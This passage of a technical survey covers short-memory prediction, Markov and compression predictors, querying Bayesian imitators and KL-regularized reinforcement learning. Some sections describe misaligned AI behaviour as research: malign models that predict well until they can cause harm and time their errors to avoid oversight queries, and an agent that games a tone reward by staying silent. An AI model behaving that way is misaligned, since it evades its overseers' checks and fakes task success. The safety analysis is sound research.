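The regret bound for context tree weighting is relative to the best tree of limited depth, which may itself predict poorly. *Prediction with a Short Memory* (Sharan, Kakade and colleagues, 2016) compares a predictor that has a short memory with one that knows the source and remembers the entire past. The result depends on the mutual information I between past and future, which is the average number of bits that knowing the past saves in predicting the whole future. The best Markov model over the last ℓ symbols has an average KL error of at most I/ℓ, so a window of I/ε symbols is enough for an error of at most ε.

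The theorem applies to any source with finite I, even one that isn't a Markov model. If I is 100 bits, a window of 1,000 symbols gives an average error of at most 0.1 bits per symbol, even if some symbols depend on others a million steps earlier.

### Why a short memory can be enough

If a predictor has forgotten something that matters, the next symbol will surprise it. But a symbol that the full past would have predicted better also reveals something about that past, and the symbol is now in the window. The past has only I bits to reveal, so the costly surprises run out. The proof makes this exact:

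1. Divide the sequence into blocks of ℓ symbols, and take a predictor that forgets everything at the start of each block.
2. Its expected extra loss on a symbol is the information that the forgotten past gives about that symbol, beyond what the earlier symbols in the block already give.
3. Over a block, these amounts add up to the information that the past shares with the whole block, which is at most I.
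4. A predictor that always sees the last ℓ symbols knows at least as much as the forgetful one at every step. Its total error per block is therefore also at most I, and its average error is at most I/ℓ.

In a hidden Markov model with n states, the current state contains everything about the past that matters for the future, so I is at most log n. For example, a source that repeats one random million-bit string forever has I of about 20 bits. A window of a few dozen bits almost always identifies the position in the string, and therefore the next bit.

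Some sources need a window as long as the theorem allows. Suppose a source prints 990 random bits, repeats the first 10 of them, and then starts again with new random bits. Its past and future share about 10 bits of information. A predictor with a window of 989 bits misses every repetition and loses 10 bits in every 1,000 symbols, or 0.01 bits per symbol, which is almost exactly the theorem's limit of 10/989.

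### The cost in data

The theorem describes the best Markov model, which a predictor still has to learn. With an alphabet of d symbols there are d^ℓ contexts of length ℓ. Sharan and colleagues prove that, for a hidden Markov model with n states, simply counting what followed each context works after d^(O(log n/ε)) observations. (This guarantee limits the difference between the probabilities, not the log loss, because plain counts give an unseen symbol a probability of zero.)

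For a source with 1,024 hidden states, the theorem requires a window of ten tokens to reach an error of 1 bit per token, which is large. Language models typically use tens of thousands of token types, and with 50,000 types there are about 10^47 possible contexts of ten tokens. Reducing the error to 0.1 bits per token requires a window of 100 tokens, and there are about 10^470 possible contexts of that length.

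With unlimited computing time, a learner would need far less data. Such a source has roughly n² + nd parameters, about 52 million in this example, and a number of observations of that order is enough for any fixed ε. Sharan and colleagues argue that no efficient method can come close to this. Their proof builds sources that contain a puzzle:

- The source has a secret list of yes-or-no values for v variables. It prints k random symbols, each naming a variable or its negation.
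- It then prints several bits. Each bit records whether an odd or even number of "yes" values appear in some subset of the k symbols. Occasionally the source prints random bits instead.

Anyone who knows the secret list can predict most of these bits. A learner with unlimited time could try every list and keep the one that fits best. An efficient learner would have to distinguish the bits from coin flips, and the proof assumes that this takes a number of examples that grows like v raised to a power proportional to k. This assumption is a conjecture by Vitaly Feldman and colleagues about how hard it is to show that no assignment satisfies nearly all the constraints in a random constraint problem. Researchers have proved the conjecture for two broad families of algorithms. A subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT would not necessarily disprove it, just as it would not necessarily rule out one-way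 functions. If the conjecture holds, efficient learners need d^(Θ(log n/ε)) observations in the worst case, so counting is close to the best they can do.

Misreading one symbol from the sources in the proof can reverse the answer. Sharan and colleagues suggest that less data may be enough for sources that remain predictable when noise corrupts some symbols, though this has not yet been proved. Human text seems to be such a source, because people can follow a message with several typing errors.

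### How far back human text depends

The theorem guarantees nothing if I is infinite, and for human text it may be. Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby (2001), in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, study how the information that N symbols share with the entire future grows with N. They simulated three chains of a billion binary symbols in which nearby symbols tend to agree:

- With a fixed strength of agreement, the shared information stayed constant, because only the last symbol matters.
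- With a new strength every 400,000 symbols, it grew like log N. A longer sample gives a better estimate of the current strength, and each unknown parameter contributes about ½ log N.
- With a separate strength for every distance between symbols, all of them redrawn at the same intervals, it grew like a power of N, because a longer sample reveals ever weaker effects.

English may resemble the third chain. In 1951 Claude Shannon asked people to guess the next letter of a text and concluded that context beyond about 100 letters hardly helps. In a 1990 reanalysis of the same data, cited by Bialek and colleagues, Hilberg found that the shared information grows roughly like √N.

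A weaker form of the theorem still holds, because step 3 of the proof uses only the information that the past shares with the next ℓ symbols. If that information is A√ℓ for some constant A, the average error is at most A/√ℓ, which shrinks to zero as ℓ grows. But halving this bound requires a window four times as long, whereas doubling the window would be enough if I were finite. Quadrupling the window raises the number of possible contexts to its fourth power.

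*Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) repeated Shannon's game with four language models in place of people. On web pages, the average log loss was still falling at a context of about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off. If the text came from a Markov source of order R, an ideal predictor's loss would stop falling at a context of R characters. Scheibner and colleagues therefore infer that characters depend directly on others nearly 10,000 characters away. The loss fell much more slowly than the data for short contexts suggest, so the error from using a short window also shrinks more slowly as the window grows. For poetry, however, the loss seemed to level off.

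A model's log loss is only an upper limit on the true entropy, so a falling loss doesn't prove that the entropy falls. But three of the four models agree almost perfectly beyond 1,000 characters, which is good evidence that it does. A count made without a language model also showed weak correlations between characters thousands of places apart. These could arise through chains of shorter links, so they don't establish direct dependence by themselves.

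A text may depend on its distant past without depending on particular distant words. For example, it could have a topic and style that the reader estimates more precisely as the text goes on. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) offers an explanation of this type, attributing the slow fall to remaining uncertainty about the text's grammar. Its formula relies on an approximation that the fitted parameters don't clearly satisfy at contexts of about 100 tokens.

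If this explanation is right, an imitator could combine a short window with a summary of the person and the subject. But keeping a summary up to date can take more memory than storing it. Feng and Meng (2026), in *Recursive Memory for Prediction and Generation*, give the example of the number of ones among the last n bits. Storing this number takes about log₂ n bits, but to update it accurately, a predictor must also know whether the bit about to leave the window is a one. For the source they study, this takes memory proportional to n.

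### Partial matching and the sequence memoizer

Prediction by partial matching (PPM), which John Cleary and Ian Witten introduced in 1984, was for years the standard Markov method for text. It finds the longest recent context it has seen before and predicts from the symbols that followed that context. It also reserves some probability for symbols that have never followed that context, and uses a shorter context to divide this share among them. Moffat's *Implementing the PPM Data Compression Scheme* (1990) gives 2.2 bits per character as PPM's best result on English. His faster version used about 2.4 bits per character and ran at 4 kilobytes per second on a small workstation.

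The sequence memoizer, from 2009, has no limit on context length. *The Sequence Memoizer* (Wood, Gasthaus and colleagues, 2011) explains why plain counting fails on long contexts. Most long contexts have occurred once or never, so the counts assign probability 1 to whatever came next. The sequence memoizer's prior assumes that each context's probabilities resemble those of the context one symbol shorter, and that a few symbols are very common and many are rare, as words are in English.

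For example, suppose a context has occurred four times, followed by "Kingdom" three times and by "States" once. A simple version of the method subtracts a discount of 0.8 from each count, which leaves 2.2 and 0.2. Dividing by four gives 0.55 and 0.05. The remaining probability of 0.4 goes to the forecast from the shorter context. If that forecast gives "Kingdom" 0.1, the total for "Kingdom" is 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.59. A word that has never followed the longer context still gets 0.4 times its probability in the shorter one. Context tree weighting, by contrast, estimates each leaf's probabilities separately.

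Gasthaus, Wood and Teh (2010), in *Lossless compression based on the Sequence Memoizer*, compared the method with other methods on the Calgary Corpus. PPM* and PPMZ are later versions of PPM. The figures are in bits per character.

| Predictor | Novel of 769,000 characters | Average of 14 files |
|---|---|---|
| PPM* | 2.40 | 2.34 |
| PPMZ | 2.21 | 2.16 |
| Context tree weighting | 2.18 | 2.24 |
| Sequence memoizer | 2.17 | 2.12 |

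The exact Bayesian forecast is intractable, so Gasthaus and colleagues keep a single random sample of some of the counts. Averaging over 100 samples improved the result on large texts by only about 0.02 bits. The approximation works well, but the mixture inequality no longer bounds its regret.

### Counting trillions of tokens

A Markov predictor can also learn from far more text than one file. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) indexed 5 trillion tokens, which made it the largest model of its kind at the time. Because a table of counts for every context would be impossibly large, it uses a suffix array, which lists all positions in the text, sorted by what comes after them. All occurrences of a phrase are then next to each other in the array, so the program can count them in about 20 milliseconds. The index takes 7 bytes per token and can stay on disk.

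To predict a token, the model finds the longest run of immediately preceding tokens that occurs in the index and uses the frequencies of the tokens that followed it there. Liu and colleagues tested this on human text with an index of 360 billion tokens, after removing documents that overlapped too much with the test set. The model gave the correct next token a probability above one half in 47 percent of cases, compared with 29 percent for a model that uses only the last four tokens. When the match covered at least 15 tokens, it did so in over 75 percent of cases.

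The median match was six tokens long. Matches in random text would typically be only two or three tokens long, so human text repeats itself far more than the worst case in the theory. But six tokens is little context for text that depends on material thousands of characters earlier.

The model often gives the true token a probability of zero, so its log loss is infinite. Liu and colleagues therefore averaged its probabilities with those of neural networks, using weights fitted to separate data. With an index of 1.8 trillion tokens, this reduced the loss of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 from 2.22 to 1.98 bits per token. The 13-billion-parameter version combined with the index did better than the larger version alone. In 2026, compressors such as Tacconelli's and *StateSMix* still use counts to supplement a neural predictor.

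### Markov predictors against neural networks

The table compares predictors on the first 100 million bytes of Wikipedia. All of them learn from the file as they compress it. The PPM figure comes from Haddadi and Teahan's *Comparing Text Compression Capabilities of Large Language Models with Traditional Compression Algorithms* (2026). The sequence memoizer figure comes from Gasthaus and colleagues, and the other three come from Tacconelli.

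| Predictor | Method | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|
| PPM | Markov | 1.91 |
| Sequence memoizer | Markov, unlimited context | 1.66 |
| PAQ8px | Mixing of hundreds of models | 1.27 |
| NNCP | Transformer | 1.19 |
| cmix | Mixing of over 2,000 models, with an LSTM | 1.17 |

Pure Markov predictors are therefore well behind the best predictors. When Gasthaus and colleagues published the sequence memoizer's result in 2010, it already trailed the best PAQ program, which reached 1.30 bits.

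The gap widens when the network has already learned from other text. *LLMZip* (2023) reports 0.71 bits per character for LLaMA-7B on Wikipedia text reduced to lower-case letters and spaces, against 1.2 for an older PAQ program. LLaMA-7B had probably seen much of Wikipedia during training. It is also far larger than the file, since 7 billion parameters at two bytes each take up 14 gigabytes. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) therefore reports results both with and without the size of the model. That size is comparable to the log(1/w) term in a mixture's regret, if the prior gives less weight to networks that take more bits to write down. Including it makes a comparison between compressors fair, but it matters less to someone who already has the network and wants to predict one more person.

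Haddadi and Teahan found the opposite. In their test, PPM needed 1.91 bits per character and a Llama model with 1 billion parameters needed 2.24. Llama also took about 12 hours, compared with a few minutes for PPM. But for Llama they stored only the rank of each true token in the model's list of guesses, then compressed the ranks with an ordinary compressor. This discards the model's probabilities, so the 2.24 figure isn't its log loss and is weak evidence of how well it predicts.

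Their tests on altered text are more useful. When they replaced each letter with another throughout the file, PPM's result stayed the same, while the language model's rose to 5.07 bits. PPM learns everything from the file, so it doesn't matter which letters the file uses. When they shuffled the words instead, PPM's output grew by only 10 percent, compared with 26 percent for the language model. This suggests that most of what PPM learns concerns spelling and common words. A Markov predictor could be the better choice for someone who writes in a private notation, but it would capture little of what that person means.

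Short records are a problem for predictors that start without any training. Tacconelli reports that PAQ8px compressed a 152-kilobyte book to 1.73 bits per character, while NNCP compressed it to 3.96, a worse result than that of the common compressor gzip. Few people have written 100 million characters, so an imitator will usually need to start from a model of other people's text.

The Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* rewards programs that compress the first billion bytes of Wikipedia within limits on time and memory. The score includes the size of the decompressor, so a large pretrained network can't win. As of April 2026, the record was 0.89 bits per character, set by fx2-cmix in September 2024. Such programs still use PPM as a component. For example, *cmix-obias*, a 2026 submission, uses a PPM forecast to adjust the output of an LSTM.

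### What a low average can hide

Sharan and colleagues read their theorem partly as a warning that average error is a poor measure where long-range structure is important, because a Markov model that can't represent that structure may still have a low average error. For example, on the source that repeats 10 bits in every 1,000, a predictor with too short a window has an average error of only 0.01 bits, but it does no better than chance on the ten predictable bits.

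The same can happen with a person's email. Suppose one word in a 1,000-word reply accepts or declines an invitation, and the choice depends on a message from last month. A predictor that is perfect on every other word and gives "yes" and "no" equal chances has an average error of 0.001 bits per word, but the recipient would still get the wrong answer half the time.

Scheibner and colleagues' measurements suggest that distant context matters most for particular tokens. As the context grew, a rising share of tokens became almost certain, which accounted for about half of the fall in average entropy. In the model they trained themselves, performance also improved much more slowly at long contexts than at short ones.

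Sharan and colleagues propose testing predictors only at chosen steps, as a question-answering test does, or giving more weight to rare symbols. They add that a similar theorem might hold for reweighted errors, in which case a predictor with a short memory could score well on those too. Testing an imitator at the most consequential steps seems safer, though someone would have to identify them in advance.

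Small errors also accumulate when a predictor generates text. An average error of 0.01 bits per token adds up to 10 bits over 1,000 tokens, so a typical text by the real person is about 1,000 times more probable under the person's own distribution than under the imitator's. In *Infini-gram*, for example, adding the counts reduced the average loss of every neural network tested, but in preliminary experiments on open-ended writing, the combined model sometimes produced an irrelevant token and then went off topic.

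Feng and Meng prove a related result about memory for certain sources with two hidden states. A predictor can make any prediction to within ε using about log(1/ε) bits of memory. To generate T symbols with a total error of at most ε, it needs about log(T/ε) bits if its memory depends only on the symbols it has printed. This extra requirement disappears when error is averaged per symbol, so the usual score doesn't reflect it. For these simple sources, the extra memory is only about 20 bits for a million symbols. A generator can avoid it by drawing a hidden state at random once and following that state, much as it could sample a whole continuation from a single member of a mixture.

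## A Bayesian imitator that asks its demonstrator for help

If an imitator can detect when it is uncertain and let the demonstrator act instead, nobody has to identify the most consequential steps in advance. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2022), Cohen, Hutter and Nanda present a Bayesian imitator that does this, which they first described in 2021. They prove that it asks for help less often over time and is unlikely to do things the demonstrator would never do.

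Earlier guarantees for imitators assumed that the environment restarts, which undoes the damage from earlier mistakes. Even then, small errors could build up, because one mistake can lead to situations that the training never covered. The querying imitator needs no restarts, since it keeps learning in the situations its actions lead to.

### The algorithm

The imitator has a class of demonstrator models, each with a prior weight. At each step, the imitator does the following:

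1. Rank the models by their current weight. Retain a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it, where α is a small number that the designer chooses.
2. Give each action the lowest probability that any retained model gives it.
3. Take each action with that probability. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, so use the leftover probability, θ, to query the demonstrator, who then chooses the action.
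4. After a query, update the weights by Bayes' rule. The imitator's own actions don't change the weights.

Suppose there are three models of how someone answers a meeting invitation:

| Model | Current weight | Accept | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

With α = 0.2, model C's weight is below the required 0.2, so the imitator retains only A and B. It accepts with probability 0.7, declines with probability 0.1 and asks with probability 0.2. With α = 0.05, it retains C as well, and the probability of asking rises to 0.7. A smaller α therefore makes the imitator more cautious but more dependent on the demonstrator.

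If A is the true model and α is 0.2, the person declines 10 percent of invitations. The imitator declines 10 percent by itself, and the person declines another 2 percent when asked, for a total of 12 percent. In general, as long as the imitator retains the true model, the total probability of any action is at most 1 + θ times what it would be if the demonstrator always acted.

### What the theorems guarantee

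Let w be the prior weight of the demonstrator's true policy and |A| the number of possible actions. The theorems assume that the true policy is in the class, which is doubtful for a real person.

The probability that the imitator retains the true policy at every step is at least 1 − α/w. If α is a thousandth of w, that is 99.9 percent. The true policy gives probability zero to any action the demonstrator would never take, so the imitator never takes such an action while it retains the true policy. This protection applies from the first step.

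The limit on queries is

E[Σ θ³] ≤ s, where s = |A| · α^(−3) · (24/w + 12),

and the sum runs over all steps, for ever. Since the sum is finite, the probability of a query must shrink to zero. The imitator may still never stop asking. For example, the cubes add up to a finite number if θ is 1/√t at step t, which gives about 2,000 queries in the first million steps. The theorem also implies that the expected number of queries in t steps is at most s^(1/3) · t^(2/3).

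Three further results hold when the imitator always retains the true policy:

- The imitator's action probabilities converge to the demonstrator's. At each step, add up the absolute differences between the two and cube the total. The expected sum of these cubes is at most s/(1 − α/w).
- Let the imitator and the demonstrator each act for t steps. The KL divergence between the resulting distributions of histories is at most s^(1/3) · t^(2/3)/(1 − α/w)² − ln(1 − α/w), so the divergence per step shrinks to zero.
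- Events that are unlikely under the demonstrator stay unlikely. If an event has probability p when the demonstrator acts for t steps, its probability with the imitator is at most t²s/(ln z − 3 ln ln(1 + z^(1/3)))³, where z = t²s/(27p).

The results about KL divergence and unlikely events also require that the environment and the demonstrator respond only to the actions, not to who chose them. A client who replies differently after learning that a machine wrote an email violates this condition.

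The limit for unlikely events falls towards zero as p does, but very slowly. It is below 1 only if p is less than roughly e^(−(t²s)^(1/3)). The limit is weak because the factors of 1 + θ from each step multiply over time, and a rare event may be one in which the imitator asks far more often than usual.

### Why disagreement must fade

The proof of the query limit shows that all the retained models end up close to the truth:

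1. Mix the n models with the highest current weights. If the predictor sees every action of the demonstrator, the total expected squared error of this mixture is at most 6/w + 3.
2. The mixtures of the top n and the top n − 1 models differ only by model n. If both mixtures are accurate, model n must be accurate too, unless its share of the mixture is tiny. A retained model has a share of at least α, so its squared error can be larger than the mixtures' only by a factor of about 1/α².
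3. The imitator retains at most 1/α models, because model n has at most 1/n of the total weight of the top n. Adding up their errors gives a limit of α^(−3) · (24/w + 12).
4. Models that are all close to the truth are close to one another. The lowest probabilities then add up to almost 1, which leaves little probability for a query.
5. The imitator learns only when it asks, which happens with probability θ. A limit on the sum of θ² therefore becomes a limit on the sum of θ³.

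A different argument shows that the imitator is likely to retain the true policy. Under Bayesian updating, the expected value of one over the true policy's weight never rises. For the weight to fall from w to α, its reciprocal must grow by a factor of w/α, and the probability of this ever happening is at most α/w. Similarly, a gambler in a fair game has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever multiplying their stake by 1,000. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) applies this result to the risk of harm. If the true theory is among the leading ones, an action's real probability of causing harm is no higher than the highest of their estimates.

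### An example with half a million models

Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator on a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. At each step, one of the clients asks for a recommendation with probability 3/8. The agent answers with four yes-or-no requirements, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. For each client and requirement, the agent says yes with a fixed probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. There are 12 of these unknown probabilities, and so 3^12 = 531,441 models. A client quits if the recommendations so far are over 100 times more probable under some other set of probabilities than under the client's own.

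In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each with α = 10^(−14), the imitator asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client quit. Clients make about 12,300 requests per run, so the demonstrator handled only about 4 percent of them.

The imitator was very cautious. At step 1,000 of one run, the leading model gave one combination of answers a probability of 0.222. The imitator used 0.111 because of a retained model with a weight of only about 1 in 5 million.

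A rough calculation explains the number of queries. Each answer gives an average of 1/3 bit of evidence for distinguishing a probability of 1/3 from one of 2/3. The weight of a wrong value falls below 10^(−14) after about 46.5 bits of evidence against it, which takes about 140 answers per client, or 420 for all three. The number of queries in this example therefore grows with log(1/α).

The theorem allows vastly more. With 17 actions (16 combinations of answers, plus doing nothing) and equal prior weights, s is about 2 × 10^50. Since θ can't exceed 1, even an imitator that always asks would satisfy the limit for the first 2 × 10^50 steps. The limit for unlikely events is also very loose, because over 32,768 steps it covers only events with a probability below about e^(−6 × 10^19). By contrast, the probability that the imitator ever drops the true policy is at most 5 in a billion. The theory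 therefore gives strong assurance that the imitator won't do what the demonstrator never does, but it puts almost no practical limit on how often the imitator will ask.

### The cost of a low prior weight

The designer must set α well below w, so the factor of α^(−3) makes the query limit grow like 1/w⁴. Each extra bit in the description of the demonstrator multiplies the limit by 16, but adds only 1 bit to the regret of a Bayes mixture. For a 1,000-bit description, the regret is at most 1,000 bits, while 1/w⁴ is about 10^1204.

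Part of this difference is unavoidable. Suppose one of a million equally weighted models is correct, and each of the others makes a single catastrophic mistake at a different step. An imitator has to ask 999,999 times to avoid every mistake. A Bayes mixture that never asks, but sees the right answer after each step, makes about 13 of the mistakes in expectation. Its log loss is low because it gives most of the mistakes a tiny probability, but low log loss is not enough if even one catastrophe is unacceptable.

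In the worst case, then, the number of queries must grow at least in proportion to 1/w. Cohen and colleagues don't know whether the true rate is closer to 1/w or to 1/w⁴.

They reply that an initial training period, in which the demonstrator acts alone, can help. The true policy's weight at the end of this period then replaces w in the query limit. If models with half the total weight confidently predict the wrong action at each step, the true policy's weight doubles each time. Twenty such steps would raise it by a factor of a million and lower the query limit by a factor of about 10^24. But training barely helps if each wrong model errs only once, at a different step.

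Researchers disagreed about which of these cases is more realistic after michaelcohen (2021) posted *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* on the Alignment Forum. Christiano was concerned about malign models, which predict well until they see a good opportunity to cause harm. Cohen expected most wrong models to fail early, so that the true model's weight would at first grow exponentially. He also argued that malign models have no incentive to spread out their errors, because doing so would use up the demonstrator's time but the benefit would go to the models that waited.

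Christiano answered that a competent malign model would avoid erring at the same time as others, because their disagreement with the honest model would trigger a query. If one malign model is 100 bits shorter than the honest one, padding it with useless bits may give around 2^100 variants. Cohen's argument may well describe ordinary models, but it doesn't improve the guarantee. He agreed that it would be hard to formalise without simply adding it as an assumption.

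In the same discussion, Vanessa Kosoy sketched an algorithm for deterministic demonstrators with two possible actions. It assumes that the malign models have a total prior weight of at most ε and the true model has at least δ. The imitator acts only if the models predicting one action outweigh those predicting the other by more than ε, so the malign models can't determine which action it takes. The number of queries to the demonstrator scales with ε/δ. That would be manageable if the malign models had only a few times the weight of the true one, but Christiano thought there was a significant chance that the ratio is 2^100 or more.

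### What linear-time programs make computable

The algorithm works with any countable class of models, including classes that no computer can search. Cohen and colleagues suggest using programs that run in linear time (proportional to the length of the history) and halving the prior weight for each extra bit of program length. This makes the imitator computable, because every program finishes within its time limit and the search can stop at some finite length. Longer programs have too little prior weight to be retained, however well they predict.

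The search is still impractically slow. Suppose the leading model is 100 bits long and has a log loss of 1,000 bits on the record so far. A program that stores the demonstrator's past actions has no loss on that record, so a program of 1,100 bits could have the same weight as the leading model. With α = 10^(−14), the imitator has to consider programs of up to about 1,146 bits, and there are about 10^345 of those. This number keeps growing as long as the demonstrator isn't fully predictable.

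If one-way functions exist, no shortcut works for every such class. For example, if the demonstrator's answers come from a pseudorandom function with a secret 128-bit key, an exact imitator would need about 130 queries, but a fast one would have to keep asking forever or guess the answers.

The minimum is easy to compute when the models are only a few trained networks. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) presents a related method for k generative models, at least s of which are safe, but nobody knows which. The method picks a model at random and draws an output from it. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities the models give it, divided by the average of all k. After R rejected outputs, it abstains. The probability of an unsafe output is at most R times the average probability of one among the s safest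 models.

With s = 1 and a single attempt, this method produces each output with the lowest probability that any model gives it, as the querying imitator does. It can therefore sample a whole text with that probability by evaluating one candidate under each model, without listing every possible text.

However, Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little, in which case the method would almost always abstain. An imitator that decides at each token whether to ask for help has the same problem. If it asks with a probability of 1 percent at each token, its chance of writing 1,000 tokens without help is about 0.004 percent.

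### Later learners that ask for help

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study learners that can make irreparable mistakes. They prove that if the demonstrator's policy is unrestricted, a learner that asks for help on a share of steps that shrinks toward zero will, in the worst case, almost certainly cause a catastrophe, even if the demonstrator never would.

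Suppose the possible situations are divided into 10,000 equal regions, and a coin flip determines the safe action in each. A learner that asks 1,000 times in a million steps has to guess in at least 9,000 regions. If each wrong guess has on average a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the learner has about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding one. This is consistent with the Bayesian imitator's query limit, because a class that covers all 2^10,000 combinations must give most of them an extremely low prior weight.

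The result changes if the learner can rely on what it saw in similar situations. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes each situation by n numbers and assumes that what the demonstrator would do in one situation is nearly as good in a nearby one. The learner follows an ordinary prediction algorithm, but asks for help if it has never seen the demonstrator choose the algorithm's proposed action in a close enough situation. It also asks at random steps to train the algorithm.

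They prove that, in the long run and without restarts, this learner earns almost as much reward per step as the demonstrator. Over T steps, both the number of queries and the lost reward grow at most like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), ignoring other factors. For a million steps, this is about 32,000 if n is 1, 530,000 if n is 10, and 930,000 if n is 100. A useful description of someone's email would probably need many more than ten numbers, so the guarantee would allow the learner to ask for help at almost every step.

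The Bayesian imitator's limit grows only like t^(2/3) and does not depend on n. It also holds when the demonstrator acts partly at random and takes the whole history into account, whereas Plaut and colleagues assume a fixed action for each situation. But the constant in front of t^(2/3) is about 6 × 10^16 in the travel agent example.

The newer method doesn't need a posterior over programs, but it is also slow. It keeps a weight for every policy in a finite set that approximates the class. The 2024 paper bounds the size of this set by (41T)^d, where T is the number of steps and d is the VC dimension of the class. The bound is about 10^76 for a million steps and d = 10. The learner must also measure the distance between situations exactly, which is like having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They expect that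 an initial record of the demonstrator's behaviour could greatly reduce the number of queries.

### Imitators as reference policies for reinforcement learning

Developers often train a language model to imitate text and then use reinforcement learning to increase its reward. A penalty on the KL divergence from the original imitator, called the reference policy, is meant to prevent behaviour that people would never show. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) prove that this penalty gives little protection if the reference policy is a Bayes mixture over all computable policies.

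Their theorem concerns any event that has never happened before and that a short program can recognise. After such an event, some policy earns almost the maximum possible reward with a small total KL divergence from the mixture:

1. For each model in the class, there is a copy that behaves identically until the event and pursues reward afterwards.
2. The copy needs only Δ extra bits, mainly to describe the event and the reward, so its prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's.
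3. The two make the same predictions until the event, so no amount of earlier data can favour the original.
4. After the event, the copies therefore still have at least a share of about 2^(−Δ) in the mixture. An agent that follows their policy pays a total penalty of at most about Δ bits.

If Δ is 100, an imitator that samples from the mixture might pursue reward with a probability of only 2^(−100), whereas an agent with a KL budget of 100 bits could pursue it with certainty. More training data hardly helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

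The direction of the divergence is part of the problem. Training an imitator keeps the KL divergence from the demonstrator to the imitator low, while the penalty limits the divergence from the agent to the imitator. Neither limits how far the agent can move from the demonstrator. If the demonstrator never takes some action but the imitator gives it a probability of 1 percent, the agent can take it 1 percent of the time without penalty.

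Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral, a language model that served as both the reference policy and a simulated student. The agent played a teacher and earned reward when the student's replies had a positive tone. With a KL budget of 20 nats for a conversation of 256 tokens, the agent learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student still earned a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the KL penalty came from the first few silent turns. After those, Mixtral predicted further silence, so staying silent added little to the penalty. GPT-3.5, another language model, rated the original model's conversations above the trained agent's in 89 percent of comparisons with the 20-nat budget and 85 percent with a 10-nat budget.

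The experiment shows that an agent can exploit an imitator's tendency to continue a simple pattern. It doesn't test the theorem's claim about reward-seeking after a new kind of event.

The proposed remedy uses the querying imitator's lowest probabilities as the reference. These are never higher than the demonstrator's own probabilities, as long as the true policy is among the retained models. Limiting the agent's KL divergence from the reference then also limits its divergence from the demonstrator, which is never larger. The agent must ask for help when the retained models disagree so much that no action stays within the limit.

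Cohen and colleagues could not test this remedy because the exact imitator is intractable. They suggest that an ensemble of networks might approximate the retained models. But where mistakes could be catastrophic, they are reluctant to recommend an ensemble without a strong argument that it covers all the relevant explanations of the demonstrator's behaviour.

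## Prediction when the human is outside the model class

The guarantees for the querying imitator require the demonstrator's exact policy to be in the model class, but no class that a computer can search quickly contains an exact description of a person. Only a weaker guarantee remains, in which the error depends on how closely some member of the class resembles the person.

### A bound with a remainder

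Let μ be the person's true distribution, ξ the mixture and ν any member of the class. For every string x of n symbols,

ln(μ(x)/ξ(x)) = ln(μ(x)/ν(x)) + ln(ν(x)/ξ(x)).

The mixture inequality limits the last term to ln(1/w(ν)). Averaging over the strings that μ might produce turns the middle term into D(ν), the total KL divergence of ν from μ over n steps. The left side becomes the mixture's own total KL divergence, which is never smaller than its total expected squared error. This holds for every member, so Veness and colleagues use the one that gives the lowest limit:

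total expected squared error ≤ min over ν of [ln(1/w(ν)) + D(ν)].

Suppose the best member diverges from the human by 0.05 nats per step and has a prior weight of 2^(−100). The prior contributes 100 bits, or 69 nats. Over 10,000 steps the divergence adds 500 nats, for a total of 569 nats, or 0.057 per step. After a million steps the prior's share is negligible, but the limit is still 0.05 nats per step, regardless of how much more data is added.

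The bound doesn't determine how an error of 0.057 per step is spread across the steps. Every forecast of a yes-or-no action could be off by 17 percentage points, or the forecasts could be near-perfect except on about 120 of the 10,000 steps, where the person is certain to do one thing and the mixture gives it a probability of 1 percent.

The best member can change as the record grows. A 20-bit model that is wrong by 0.1 nats per step gives a tighter error bound than the 100-bit model for the first 1,109 steps, and a looser one after that. If some member's divergence grows more slowly than the number of steps, the average error per step still shrinks to zero. For example, if the divergence is √n nats after n steps, the average error is at most about 0.001 after a million steps.

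### Where the weight goes

Suppose a person accepts 60 percent of invitations at random, and the class contains only a model that accepts 20 percent and one that accepts 80 percent. The KL divergence from the person is 0.105 nats per step for the 80 percent model and 0.382 for the 20 percent model. The 80 percent model's log-likelihood lead therefore grows by an average of 0.277 nats per step, and its weight approaches 1. The mixture's forecast converges to 0.8, which is 0.2 too high.

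The weight tends to move to the member nearest to the truth in KL divergence. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, reviews theorems that establish this under regularity conditions, and notes that more data generally doesn't fix the misspecification.

The model nearest the human in KL divergence may still act badly in rare situations, because the divergence is averaged over the whole record. Suppose model A diverges from the human by 0.05 nats on ordinary steps and matches the human exactly in emergencies, which make up one step in 1,000. Model B diverges by only 0.04 nats on ordinary steps, but gives the right action a 1 percent probability in emergencies. B is nearer, because its average divergence is 0.045 nats and A's is 0.050. If the two start with equal weight, B typically has more than 10^23 times the weight of A after 10,000 steps. The imitator then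 does the wrong thing in 99 percent of emergencies.

Log loss can also exclude a good model because of a single odd event. A model that gives a probability of 10^(−30) to a slip the person does make loses about 100 bits on that slip. Jewson warns that removing one outlier, or slightly changing how a model treats improbable events, can greatly change the conclusions.

### A regression where Bayes predicts badly

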